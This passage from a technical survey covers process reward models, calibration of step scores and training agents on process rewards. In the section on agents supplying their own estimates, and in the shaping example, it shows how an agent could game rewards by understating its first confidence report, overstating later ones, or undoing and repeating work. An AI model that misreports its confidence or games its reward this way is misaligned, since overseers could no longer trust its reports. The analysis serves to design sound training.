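TextWorld, the set of text adventures, was a partial exception. On tasks with mixed results both before and after training, within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but did not rise over whole attempts. The calibration reward may not have caused these gains. Across all tasks with mixed results, within-task AUROC over the first three steps was 0.476 before training, 0.506 after it and 0.517 in the control run, all close to chance. Task success also rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, which changed the set of attempts being compared.

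Two more live tests were largely inconclusive. On WebShop, the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts, too few to judge its ranking within tasks. For Qwen2.5-14B on ALFWorld, pooled AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but the interval for the change included 0.

Training on recorded attempts produced larger gains that are harder to interpret. Pooled AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.681 on ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 on TextWorld and from 0.462 to 0.850 on WebShop. A simple model given only the step number and the length of the agent's reply scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799 on the same benchmarks. After Hathidara removed the influence of those two quantities, the trained reports still scored 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so they contained some other information. One recorded attempt per task is not enough to tell whether that information concerned the task or the attempt. The exact form of the calibration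 reward made little difference on WebShop, where six forms gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, compared with 0.559 for training without any calibration reward.

Agents may learn about tasks first because of how the reward works. When all six attempts at a task fail, the steps with the lowest confidence receive the highest reward, so training lowers the agent's reports for that task from the first step onward. Such groups contain no successful attempt to compare with the failed ones. Hathidara concludes that agents will need training signals that contrast attempts at the same task to learn what distinguishes success from failure.

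## How process reward models are built and checked against outcomes

A process reward model (PRM) scores an agent's steps without relying on the agent's reports about itself. Like those reports, its scores can be far too high or fail to separate good attempts from bad ones. Whether a score of 0.8 should match an 80% chance of success depends on what the developer trained the PRM to predict.

### From labelled attempts to a trained model

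An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished attempt. To train one, a developer collects many attempts and labels each one 1 or 0 by its result. The model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a number r between 0 and 1 instead of the next word. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −[Y ln r + (1 − Y) ln(1 − r)].

This loss is the negative log score, so it is lowest on average when r equals the success rate of similar attempts in the training data.

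Developers can also train on pairs of attempts in which one is better than the other. The loss is then −ln σ(R₁ − R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the better and worse attempts and σ is the function that converts log-odds into a probability. As Liu and colleagues point out, this loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged, so scores trained this way can rank attempts but are not probabilities.

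A process reward model (PRM) uses the same cross-entropy loss, summed over the steps. Each step has its own label, and the PRM scores it from the task and the steps so far. The developer also has to decide where each step ends. For an agent, each turn is a natural step. Written solutions have no fixed boundaries, so some methods merge neighbouring sentences or split the text where the model's confidence drops.

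Converting continuations into binary labels can distort a PRM's scores. Math-Shepherd, a well-known mathematics training set, estimates a step's quality from the share of continuations that reach the right answer, but according to Pisano and Navigli, its labels are only "good" or "bad". If a step counts as good when at least one of eight continuations succeeds, a prefix with a success probability of 0.2 is labelled "good" with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would therefore score it 0.83 rather than 0.2. Using the share itself as the target avoids this. Pisano and Navigli use graded targets for their planning puzzles, with 0.5 for a move that the solver will have to undo, 0.75 for a valid detour and 1 for a move on a shortest solution. Predicting these numbers worked better than sorting steps into classes.

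A PRM can also learn from its own later scores. The success probability q_t equals the average of its possible next values, so the score after the next step can serve as a target for the current one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs this way in *TDRM* and reduced the average mismatch between neighbouring scores from 0.281 to 0.174. When the PRM picked the best of many mathematics solutions, accuracy improved by up to 6.6%. But smoother scores are not always more accurate, because the true success probability can change sharply. The shop agent's halves in one step when the agent runs the visible tests, after which it tends to stop. The targets in *TDRM* also include a length-dependent reward for correct steps, so they are not pure success probabilities.

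Some PRMs write an analysis of each step before they score it. In one comparison that Liu and colleagues cite, a PRM that did this picked one of 32 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, and its pick was correct about 87% of the time. A PRM with the same base model that gave only a number picked correctly about 80% of the time. Writing the analysis takes more time and compute for every score.

### Three meanings of a step score

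A PRM score can express any of these quantities:

- whether the step is correct
- the success probability of the prefix, q_t
- the change that the step made to that probability, q_t − q_(t−1)

Suppose the shop agent writes the right comparison at step 3 in 90% of runs, and 30% of continuations from there succeed. In the other 10%, it writes the comparison backwards. The visible tests then fail, which often leads the agent to search the code for other faulty comparisons, and 45% of continuations succeed. The success probability before step 3 is therefore 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.315.

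| Step 3 | Step correct? | Success probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right comparison | Yes | 0.30 | −0.015 |
| Backwards comparison | No | 0.45 | +0.135 |

After the backwards edit, three PRMs could give different scores and all be accurate. A PRM for step correctness should give a score near 0. A PRM for success should give 0.45, meaning failure is still slightly more likely than success. A PRM for change should give a positive score, because the mistake made success more likely for this particular agent.

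The last two meanings give the same ranking of possible next actions from the same prefix, because subtracting 0.315 from every candidate's success probability does not change their order. Across prefixes, the rankings can differ greatly. A useless action on an easy task may leave the success probability at 0.90, while an excellent action on a hard task raises it from 0.05 to 0.20.

Published definitions of a PRM's score vary. The PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* learned from human judgments of correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far. Liu and colleagues describe PRMs with two outputs, one for correctness and one for eventual success. They also describe StepWiser, a PRM that learns from relative changes in the success rate. A developer who downloads a PRM should find out which of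 these it predicts before comparing its scores with outcomes.

### Combining step scores

To compare whole attempts, a developer must combine each attempt's step scores into one number. Each method rests on an assumption about how steps lead to success. In the failed shop repair, the steps scored 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 for correctness. The steps in the successful repair, in which the agent corrected its backwards edit, might have scored 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95.

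| Rule | Failed repair | Successful repair | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.22 | 0.07 | Every step must be right, and each score is the chance that a step is right if the earlier ones were |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.10 | The worst step decides the result |
| Last | 0.30 | 0.95 | The last score reflects everything that came before |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.84 | Good steps can make up for bad ones |

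The product and the minimum rank the failed repair above the successful one, because neither allows for recovery. The last score gives the right order here, but partly by luck, because each score applies to a single step. A careful final submission would have scored well even if the agent had never fixed its earlier mistake.

If each score is the probability of success given the steps so far, the last score is the natural choice for the overall score, since it already includes the effect of earlier steps. Multiplying the scores would count the same risk repeatedly. Three successive scores of 0.6 would multiply to 0.22, although the chance of success is still 0.6.

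The product of the step scores shrinks as steps are added. With a score of 0.98 at every step, it is 0.90 after 5 steps and 0.55 after 30. Adding the scores favors longer runs instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses a sum but gives earlier steps less weight. Without that discount, ten steps at 0.5 would total 5.0, while four steps at 0.9 would total 3.6. Liu and colleagues cite one experiment as evidence that the best rule for combining scores may depend on the PRM's design, so a developer has to test several.

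### Reward models for agents

PRMs are harder to train for agents than for written solutions, because restarting an agent from a prefix takes a lot of work and its steps are harder to judge. *AgentPRM*, one of the earlier attempts, used recorded runs from three simulated environments, including WebShop. According to Liu and colleagues, the model learns both the expected success after an action ("promise") and the change the action brings ("progress").

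Expert labels can also teach a model to judge an agent's steps. Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on 800 of their labelled attempts, rewarding it for agreeing with the experts. On the other 200 attempts, its agreement with them rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. The benchmark has five attempts at each task, so unless the split kept those five together, some of the gain may come from testing the model on tasks it had seen in training.

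Another approach is to check the agent's intermediate results. The verifier in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares them with explicit conditions of the task and with recorded evidence, then assigns each score to the step that produced the result. For the shop repair, one such result could be a list of every file that compares a total with 50. This approach works best for tasks whose requirements can be stated in advance.

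### Step scores from post-training

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtains step scores without step labels or a separate reward model. It compares a language model before reinforcement learning (the reference) with the same model afterward. If training made an action much more likely, the action probably leads to more reward.

The mathematics behind this starts from the usual training objective, which rewards the model but penalises it for moving away from the reference. At a given point in the text, let π_ref(a) be the reference's probability for a possible next token a, and let Q(a) be the expected future reward after that token, less future penalties. The best new probabilities π(a) maximise

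Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

π(a) = π_ref(a) × exp((Q(a) − V) / β),

with V chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. V is also the value of the position before the model picks a token. Taking logarithms gives

Q(a) − V = β ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)).

The left side is what reinforcement learning calls an advantage, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the value of the position, so Oh and colleagues call the right side the *progress advantage*. If training raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, its log-ratio is ln 3 = 1.10. If training lowered it from 0.4 to 0.1, the log-ratio is −1.39. β is the same for every token, so it isn't needed for ranking.

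Earlier methods used the same ratio to recover the reward itself, but only for text generation, where each token fully determines the next state. An agent's environment can respond to the same action in different ways, but the equation for the advantage still holds because Q already averages over those responses.

Oh and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B eight times on each task and used different scores to pick one attempt. The tasks covered tool calls (BFCL), simulated shopping (WebShop), general work with tools (AgentDojo) and airline customer service (τ²-Airline). The table gives success rates in percent. ThinkPRM-14B is a PRM trained on step-by-step reasoning.

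| Choice | BFCL | WebShop | AgentDojo | τ²-Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attempt of the eight | 38.5 | 26.4 | 89.0 | 64.8 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 40.0 | 33.0 | 88.7 | 58.0 |
| Progress advantage | 42.5 | 42.0 | 91.8 | 72.0 |
| Perfect choice | 48.0 | 49.0 | 94.8 | 78.0 |
| One run, always the likeliest token | 42.5 | 21.0 | 94.8 | 60.0 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, ThinkPRM-14B scored 54.9%, hardly better than the 54.7% from choosing at random, while the progress advantage reached 62.1%. But most of that gain came from WebShop and the airline tasks. On the other two benchmarks, a single run that always took the most likely token did as well or better with an eighth of the compute. A simple signal based on the agent's least confident steps also reached 72% on the airline tasks.

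The progress advantage also predicted success on single attempts. Across four models, its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.87 on 50 airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on 114 retail tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same retail attempts, its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for three of the four models. Because there was only one attempt per task, these figures may partly reflect which tasks were hard.

Oh and colleagues picked the best way of combining token and step scores for each use, which inflates their results, although a single fixed combination still beat the other methods. For choosing among attempts, taking the mean over the tokens in each step and then the minimum over steps worked well. For predicting success, taking the maximum over tokens and then the mean over steps worked better.

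The choice of reference model may matter more. Companies rarely publish the exact version of a model from just before reinforcement learning, so Oh and colleagues mostly used earlier public versions. They tested the effect by training a small Qwen2.5 model themselves on two puzzle games. In Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto marked squares, selection using the exact version from before training found a successful attempt among 128 for each of 64 starting positions. Selection using the public base model was only 4.1 percentage points better than random choice.

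The equation also assumes that training produced the best possible model for its reward, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge is nearly impossible to verify for public models. That reward may have measured something other than success at the present task, such as pleasing human raters or solving mathematics problems. The scores have no fixed scale, so converting them into probabilities requires attempts with known outcomes.

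### Comparing scores with continuations

Park and colleagues used their continuations of mathematics solutions to test whether PRM scores match a prefix's probability of success. For each prefix, they compared the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with the share of continuations that succeeded. They then fine-tuned the PRM on continuations for problems from the MATH training set and repeated the test on MATH-500, which contains similar problems, and on 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Their Brier scores use the squared gap between the PRM score and the observed success rate, rather than a single outcome, so a perfect PRM would score close to 0.

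| Model that continues | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

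Nearly all the errors before fine-tuning were overestimates. The Brier score improved most for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, falling from 0.414 to 0.069. Much of this improvement came from lowering the predictions overall. R1-Qwen-7B solves about 14% of these problems, and if the average success rate from its prefixes is similar, always predicting 0.14 would give a Brier score of at most 0.12.

Part of the original error arose because the PRM learned to recognise correct steps, not to predict whether a particular model would solve the problem. A weak model can easily fail after a correct step, so a high score may be right about the step but overestimate the chance of a correct final answer. The PRM's input also includes only the problem and the steps so far, with no information about which model will continue. On MATH-500, a single attempt succeeds 22.6% of the time for Llama-3.2-1B and 79.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.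 Before the first step, the PRM has to give both models the same score for a problem, which adds at least 0.08 to the average squared error.

The fine-tuning method is *quantile regression*. For each prefix, the corrected PRM outputs three numbers, which should exceed the observed success rate in 10%, 50% and 90% of similar cases. For the first number, training penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the output towards the low end of the plausible range. The second number, the median, is the forecast in the table. Park and colleagues also tried corrections that use only the score, such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression. These helped with weak models that the PRM always overrated but generally failed on AIME, because a score of 0.8 can correspond to different success rates on easy and hard problems.

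One measure got worse after fine-tuning for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500. The *average calibration error*, which is ECE with every bin weighted equally, rose from 0.098 to 0.123, while ECE fell from 0.098 to 0.086. Equal weighting may explain the rise, because a bin with a few unusual prefixes counts as much as a bin with thousands. The rise may also be an error in the published table. Before fine-tuning, the two measures agree to four decimal places for all six models on MATH-500, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, but they differ widely on AIME.

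### A full curve from optimal transport

Quantile regression fixes its quantiles during training, and its separate outputs can contradict each other. A PRM might give 0.30 as the 10% quantile and 0.25 as the median, although the median can't be the lower of the two. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another while minimizing a measure of the distance moved. For single numbers and squared distance, the best mapping preserves order, so the lowest values map to the lowest and the median to the median. Ma and colleagues train two neural networks to learn such a mapping from the PRM's internal activations. For each prefix, the result is a curve that gives an estimated success probability at any quantile and never falls as the quantile rises.

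With the same Qwen PRM, Ma and colleagues' optimal transport method lowered the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH-500 and 66% on AIME, while their version of quantile regression lowered it by 25% and 47%. The comparison favours optimal transport in two ways. They used the mean of the curve as the forecast for optimal transport but the median for quantile regression, and the mean is the better choice for squared error. They also trained only a single layer on top of the PRM for quantile regression, while Park and colleagues adjusted weights inside it. Both methods were trained on some of the MATH-500 problems.

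For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, Ma and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.716 for the uncorrected PRM, while Park and colleagues report 0.414, although both used the same published set of continuations. Ma and colleagues' corrected scores, 0.295 with optimal transport and 0.301 with quantile regression, therefore cannot be compared with the earlier 0.069.

Correction can also make a PRM's estimates worse. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data was much less overconfident on AIME before correction. Optimal transport and quantile regression, both trained on easier problems, raised its Brier score for R1-Qwen-7B from 0.172 to 0.466 and 0.310, respectively.

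### How many samples to draw

Calibrated scores can tell a developer how many attempts to run. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For at least one success with probability C,

1 − (1 − p)^N ≥ C, so (1 − p)^N ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

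N ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. For C = 0.95 and p = 0.2, this is 13.4, so the developer needs 14 attempts. If an overconfident PRM gives 0.6 instead, the formula yields 3.3, or 4 attempts. At the true p of 0.2, at least one of those 4 succeeds only 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time.

Underestimating p reduces accuracy less than overestimating it. If p is 0.6 and the PRM's estimate is 0.2, the developer runs 14 attempts when 4 would be enough. Park and colleagues therefore use the 10% quantile in the formula, with C = 0.99 and a limit of 64 attempts. The table shows how often the chosen solution was right on MATH-500, with the average number of attempts in brackets.

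| Model | One attempt | Fixed number | Adaptive, original PRM | Adaptive, corrected PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% (64) | 22.8% (1) | 46.2% (41) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% (64) | 79.9% (1) | 83.7% (15) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% (64) | 75.7% (1) | 85.7% (20) |

The original PRM overestimated the chance of success so much that the formula gave about one attempt for almost every problem. This number was the same for all six models because the PRM's scores did not distinguish between them. With the corrected PRM, the method kept most of the benefit of 64 attempts and made about four times as many attempts on the hardest problems as on the easiest. On AIME, it still used between 91% and 100% of the full budget.

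The formula also applies partway through a solution. If a search keeps eight prefixes, each with a success probability of at least 0.2, sampling two continuations from each is enough to reach C = 0.95.

Uncertainty about p raises the number of attempts needed. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. With the average, 0.3, the formula gives 9 attempts for C = 0.95, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 81%, because nine attempts are often too few when p is 0.1. Reaching 95% takes 22 attempts. Ma and colleagues account for this by averaging the chance of success over the whole curve instead of using a single value of p.

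All these calculations guarantee only that a right answer is among the attempts. The developer still has to find it.

### Step-error benchmarks and best-of-N selection

Developers more often evaluate PRMs with step-error benchmarks or *best-of-N selection*. Step-error benchmarks test whether a PRM finds mistakes. ProcessBench has about 3,400 mathematics solutions in which experts marked the first error, and PRMBench has about 83,000 steps and covers different types of error. In best-of-N selection, the PRM chooses one of N finished attempts, and developers measure how often the choice is right.

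| Check | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | Whether scores match a given model's chance of success | Whether the steps themselves are right |
| Step-error benchmarks | Whether the PRM recognises wrong steps | Whether the agent will recover, and whether scores work as probabilities |
| Best-of-N selection | Whether the highest-scoring attempt succeeds | The size of the scores, and the steps behind the choice |

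A PRM can do well on one check and poorly on another. Park and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B because it was the best small open PRM on PRMBench, yet its scores greatly overestimated success on AIME. It was still good at selection, which depends only on the order of the scores, and raised R1-Qwen-7B from 75.6% to 86.4% on MATH-500.

Park and colleagues considered the scores of ReasonEval, another PRM in the same study, fairly well calibrated from the start, though Ma and colleagues measured errors on AIME about as large as those of the Qwen PRM. When ReasonEval chose among 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B, 62.8% of its choices were right, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt.

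PRMs are often better than outcome reward models at picking a correct solution from a set. Liu and colleagues collected results for Math-Shepherd in which the PRM chose among 256 solutions by Llama2-70B. Its choice was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome model. For solutions by DeepSeek-67B, the figures were 47.0% and 45.3%.

Fan and colleagues compared several language models as judges of eight agent attempts at each GAIA task. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as the judge, choosing the first attempt marked as successful was right on 56.6% of tasks. Using the judge's step labels to choose among the attempts marked as successful raised this to 64.2%. A majority vote was right on 49.1% of tasks, and choosing a correct attempt whenever there was one would have reached 77.4%. The percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, so the improvement from using step labels is four tasks.

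A preview of Gemini 3 Flash matched the experts on 73.8% of GAIA steps, against 60.2% for DeepSeek, but with the same two-stage method it picked a successful attempt for 58.5% of tasks, three fewer tasks than DeepSeek. Across all 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested, however, accuracy on steps and accuracy on final results had a correlation of 0.81.

The labelling rule had a larger effect on selection. By default, a step that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong. When DeepSeek instead judged each step on its own, its selection accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9%, a difference of seven tasks. With thinking switched off, the same change raised its accuracy from 49.1% to 52.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the default rule helps only if the judge can reliably tell which later steps depend on a mistake.

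## How to train on process rewards together with outcome rewards

Developers can also use step scores as rewards when training the agent. If they train on outcomes alone, they have to divide credit for one result among many steps, which researchers call the *credit assignment* problem.

GRPO, which compares several attempts at one task, gives each attempt the advantage

(its reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

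Every step of the attempt gets this same number. If one of four shop repairs succeeds, the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each step of the successful repair gets +1.73 and each step of the other three gets −0.58. An edit that appears in all four attempts gets a total of 0, so unfair credit cancels out over many attempts, but slowly. If one choice raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.35, the agent has to try each option about 700 times before the difference in success rate is twice its standard error.

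A group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing to training, because all its advantages are 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used groups of 16. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, 72% of groups that size contain no success. Longer attempts make the problem worse, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), which lists several methods that derive step-level signals from outcomes. One of them, GiGPO, groups steps by the state in which the agent took them.

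### Where the process reward enters

The simplest method mixes the two rewards before GRPO compares the attempts. Zhang and colleagues use

reward = a × PRM score + (1 − a) × outcome.

When the outcome and the PRM score are weighted equally (a = 0.5), two correct solutions with PRM scores of 0.9 and 0.5 earn rewards of 0.95 and 0.75, so training favours the one with better reasoning. On small models, this approach matched baselines trained on 50,100 examples using only 2,500. However, the formula still gives every token in a solution the same advantage.

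A second method keeps the rewards separate. Each step gets the attempt's outcome advantage plus the process rewards from that step onward, so two steps of the same attempt can get different credit.

A third method compares each turn's reward with the rewards other attempts earned at the same turn. But by turn 10 the attempts have different histories, and an action can look good merely because the agent had more left to discover in that attempt. *ECHO* (2026) also compares turn rewards across attempts, but it bases each reward on what the agent could already infer in that attempt.

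### Rewarding changes in the chance of success

Suppose an estimator gives the probability of success before each of four actions, and the attempt succeeds. The reward for each action is the next estimate minus the estimate before that action. For the last action, the outcome replaces the next estimate.

| Action | Estimate before | Estimate after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
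| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 (outcome) | +0.2 |

The rewards add up to 0.6, which is the outcome minus the first estimate. The estimates in between cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is Y − 0.4 even if those estimates are wrong.

Training can credit each action with only the change in the estimate at that step, or with the sum of all rewards from that step on. The first method gives action 2 a credit of −0.3. The second gives it 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, because the attempt succeeded. If the estimates equal the true success probability q_t, both methods give an action the same credit on average, but the first is much less noisy. For example, if an action raises q_t from 0.30 to 0.35, the first method always gives it +0.05. The second gives it +0.70 in the 35% of attempts that succeed and −0.30 in the rest, which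 also averages +0.05.

The first method depends on accurate estimates, because any error in them becomes an error in the credit. The second isn't affected by errors in later estimates, but it amounts to training on the outcome with a different baseline. If GRPO adds up the changes in the estimate over the whole attempt, they have no effect. All attempts at a task start from the same estimate, so subtracting the group average removes it and leaves the outcome-only advantages.

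### The classic result on reward shaping

Adding rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved when it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. For a move from situation s to situation s′, the added reward must have the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ, the *potential*, is a number attached to each situation and γ is the discount on future rewards. For tasks that end, the conditions are:

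- Φ is a fixed function of the situation, which for an agent means its history and surroundings.
- γ is the same discount that the training objective uses.
- Φ is 0 once the attempt has ended.
- The original outcome reward stays in place.

The example above meets these conditions if a fixed model supplies the estimates and γ is 1. For the last action, the agent receives the outcome reward of 1 plus a shaping reward of 0 − 0.8, which gives the +0.2 in the table. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping changes the best behaviour in at least some tasks. For example, suppose a developer rewards rises in the estimate but does not penalise falls. If the estimate goes from 0.3 to 0.5, back to 0.3 and up to 0.5 again, the agent receives 0.4 instead of 0.2, so it could increase its reward by undoing and repeating its own work.

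The theorem covers which behaviour is best but not how quickly training finds it. A poor potential can slow learning even though it leaves the goal unchanged.

### Why the agent cannot supply its own estimates

The guarantee fails if the estimates are the agent's own confidence reports. The agent chooses its reports, so they are actions and cannot serve as a fixed potential. With reports c_0, c_1, …, c_(T−1), the rewards add up to Y − c_0, so the agent earns more by lowering its first report.

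| Reports | Last action uses | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 | Outcome of 1 | 0.6 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 | Outcome of 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 | Last report | 0.4 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.3, 1 | Last report | 1.0 |

In the last row, the agent earns the maximum even if the attempt fails. Using the outcome stops the agent from gaining by overstating its last report, but it can still gain by understating its first. GRPO would quickly teach the agent to do this, because two successful attempts with first reports of 0.6 and 0.2 earn 0.4 and 0.8, and training reinforces the lower report.

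The intermediate reports cancel out of the total reward, so the agent has no reason to make them honest. They stop cancelling if the developer discounts future rewards but leaves the discount factor γ out of the shaping formula. Report c_t then adds γ^(t−1) × (1 − γ) × c_t to the total, so the agent gains by overstating it. If training credits each report only with its change from the previous one, the agent has an even stronger reason to report high values after the first step.

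A reward for honest confidence does not repair this when the developer adds it to the same total. Take the first report, c, and let p be the true success probability. With a squared-error penalty of weight λ, the expected reward that depends on c is

−c − λ(c − p)²,

which is highest at c = p − 1/(2λ). With λ = 1, an agent with an 80% chance of success does best by reporting 0.30.

Training therefore needs estimates that the agent cannot simply choose. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), one model searches for evidence and a second model answers the question from the evidence so far. The searcher's reward for each turn is the change in the score of that evidence and answer. A developer can also train the agent's stated beliefs separately from its reasoning and actions. A baseline in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026)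 has the agent write a list of beliefs before each action, then trains the list on a belief reward and the reasoning and actions on the outcome. The belief reward includes a language model's judgment of whether the beliefs account for the newest observation. It also rewards variety in certainty words, such as "confirmed" and "probable", which is a poor incentive when every belief is confirmed.

### Experiments on mathematics and code

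*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) combines the outcome reward with a reward for each step. The step reward is the change in the probability that a second model, the *prover*, would succeed if it took over the solution at that point. Each step is credited only with its own change, so the changes don't cancel. The shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to this version, and its benefit depends on the choice of prover.

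If the prover is the model in training, the changes in its chance of success add no information to the outcome reward, and the training update points in the same direction. A very strong prover is also useless, because it succeeds whichever step the model takes. If the model's chance of success p is 10% after one step and 20% after another, a prover that makes K attempts with the model and always recognises a right answer succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K after each step.

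| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Setlur and colleagues trained a verifier to predict these changes and used it in reinforcement learning on MATH problems with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. The combined reward improved accuracy by 11% and 15% over the starting models, and by more than 7% over outcome-only training for both. It matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the iterations. This comparison somewhat favours the combined reward because the iteration count excludes the many continuations needed to train the verifier. The fine-tuned 2B model was the best prover for both sizes, so a prover can be weaker than the model it helps.

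The combined reward also kept the model's solutions more varied. With 64 or more samples per problem, the 2B model trained only on outcome rewards was less likely to produce a correct solution than the fine-tuned model was before reinforcement learning. Outcome-only training lowers the probability of every step in a failed solution, including the good ones, which may be why it makes solutions less varied.

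*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the separate continuations with a method called PRIME. PRIME trains a second language model to predict outcomes and uses it as the process reward model (PRM). Each token's reward comes from the log-ratio of the probabilities that the PRM and a reference model assign to it. PRIME updates the PRM after every round of attempts using only the new outcomes, so it needs no step labels. The paper compares PRIME with outcome-only training on seven benchmarks, starting from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

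| Accuracy (%) | Outcome only, 240 rounds | PRIME, 160 rounds | PRIME, 240 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 47.0 | 42.2 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 36.4 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.4 | 38.7 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 28.3 | 26.7 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7 | 25.6 | 27.5 |
| Average | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.0 |

After 240 rounds each, PRIME led outcome-only training by 4.1 points. But a PRIME round took 680 seconds and an outcome-only round 531, so 240 outcome-only rounds take as long as about 187 PRIME rounds. PRIME's average was 36.5 at round 160 and 41.0 at round 240, so its lead after equal time is probably smaller than 4.1 points. PRIME compares more favourably on success during training, where it reached the outcome-only run's final level in 40% of the rounds and about half the training time. In a comparison of 800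 rounds, it was 3.7% ahead.

It is less clear that PRIME's gains came from finer credit. Without discounting, the token rewards from any point onward sum to the PRM's score for the finished answer minus its score for the prefix. Cui and colleagues also tested a version that only subtracts the prefix score from the outcome, and it did much worse. The two versions differ by the score for the finished answer, which is the same for every token. At least part of PRIME's advantage in that test therefore came from a second, learned judgment of the whole answer. Including this judgment also violates the shaping theorem's condition that the potential be 0 at the end.

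### Experiments on agents

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained Qwen3 models to play Twenty Questions, in which the agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. After each answer, they measured the probability b_t that the agent's own model gave to the secret word. This is a token probability, and the agent never states it. The reward for a turn is

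outcome + λ × max(ln b_t − ln b_(t−1), 0) + penalties,

where the penalties discourage long games, repeated questions and formatting errors. The agent doesn't know the secret word, so it can't raise b_t just by claiming to be confident. It has to ask a question whose answer points towards the word.

The control was GRPO with one advantage per game. It started from the same fine-tuned model and had a similar penalty for long games. Both methods were tested on 433 new words.

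| Success rate (%) | Before RL | Outcome-based GRPO | With belief rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0 | 16.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 24.4 | 33.7 |

The gains carried over to tasks the agents had not trained on. The 4B agent beat the control by 28.5 percentage points on murder mysteries with five suspects and by 11.1 on simulated customer service. But the belief-reward agents also trained with a separate advantage for each turn, so the comparison doesn't show how much the beliefs contributed on their own.

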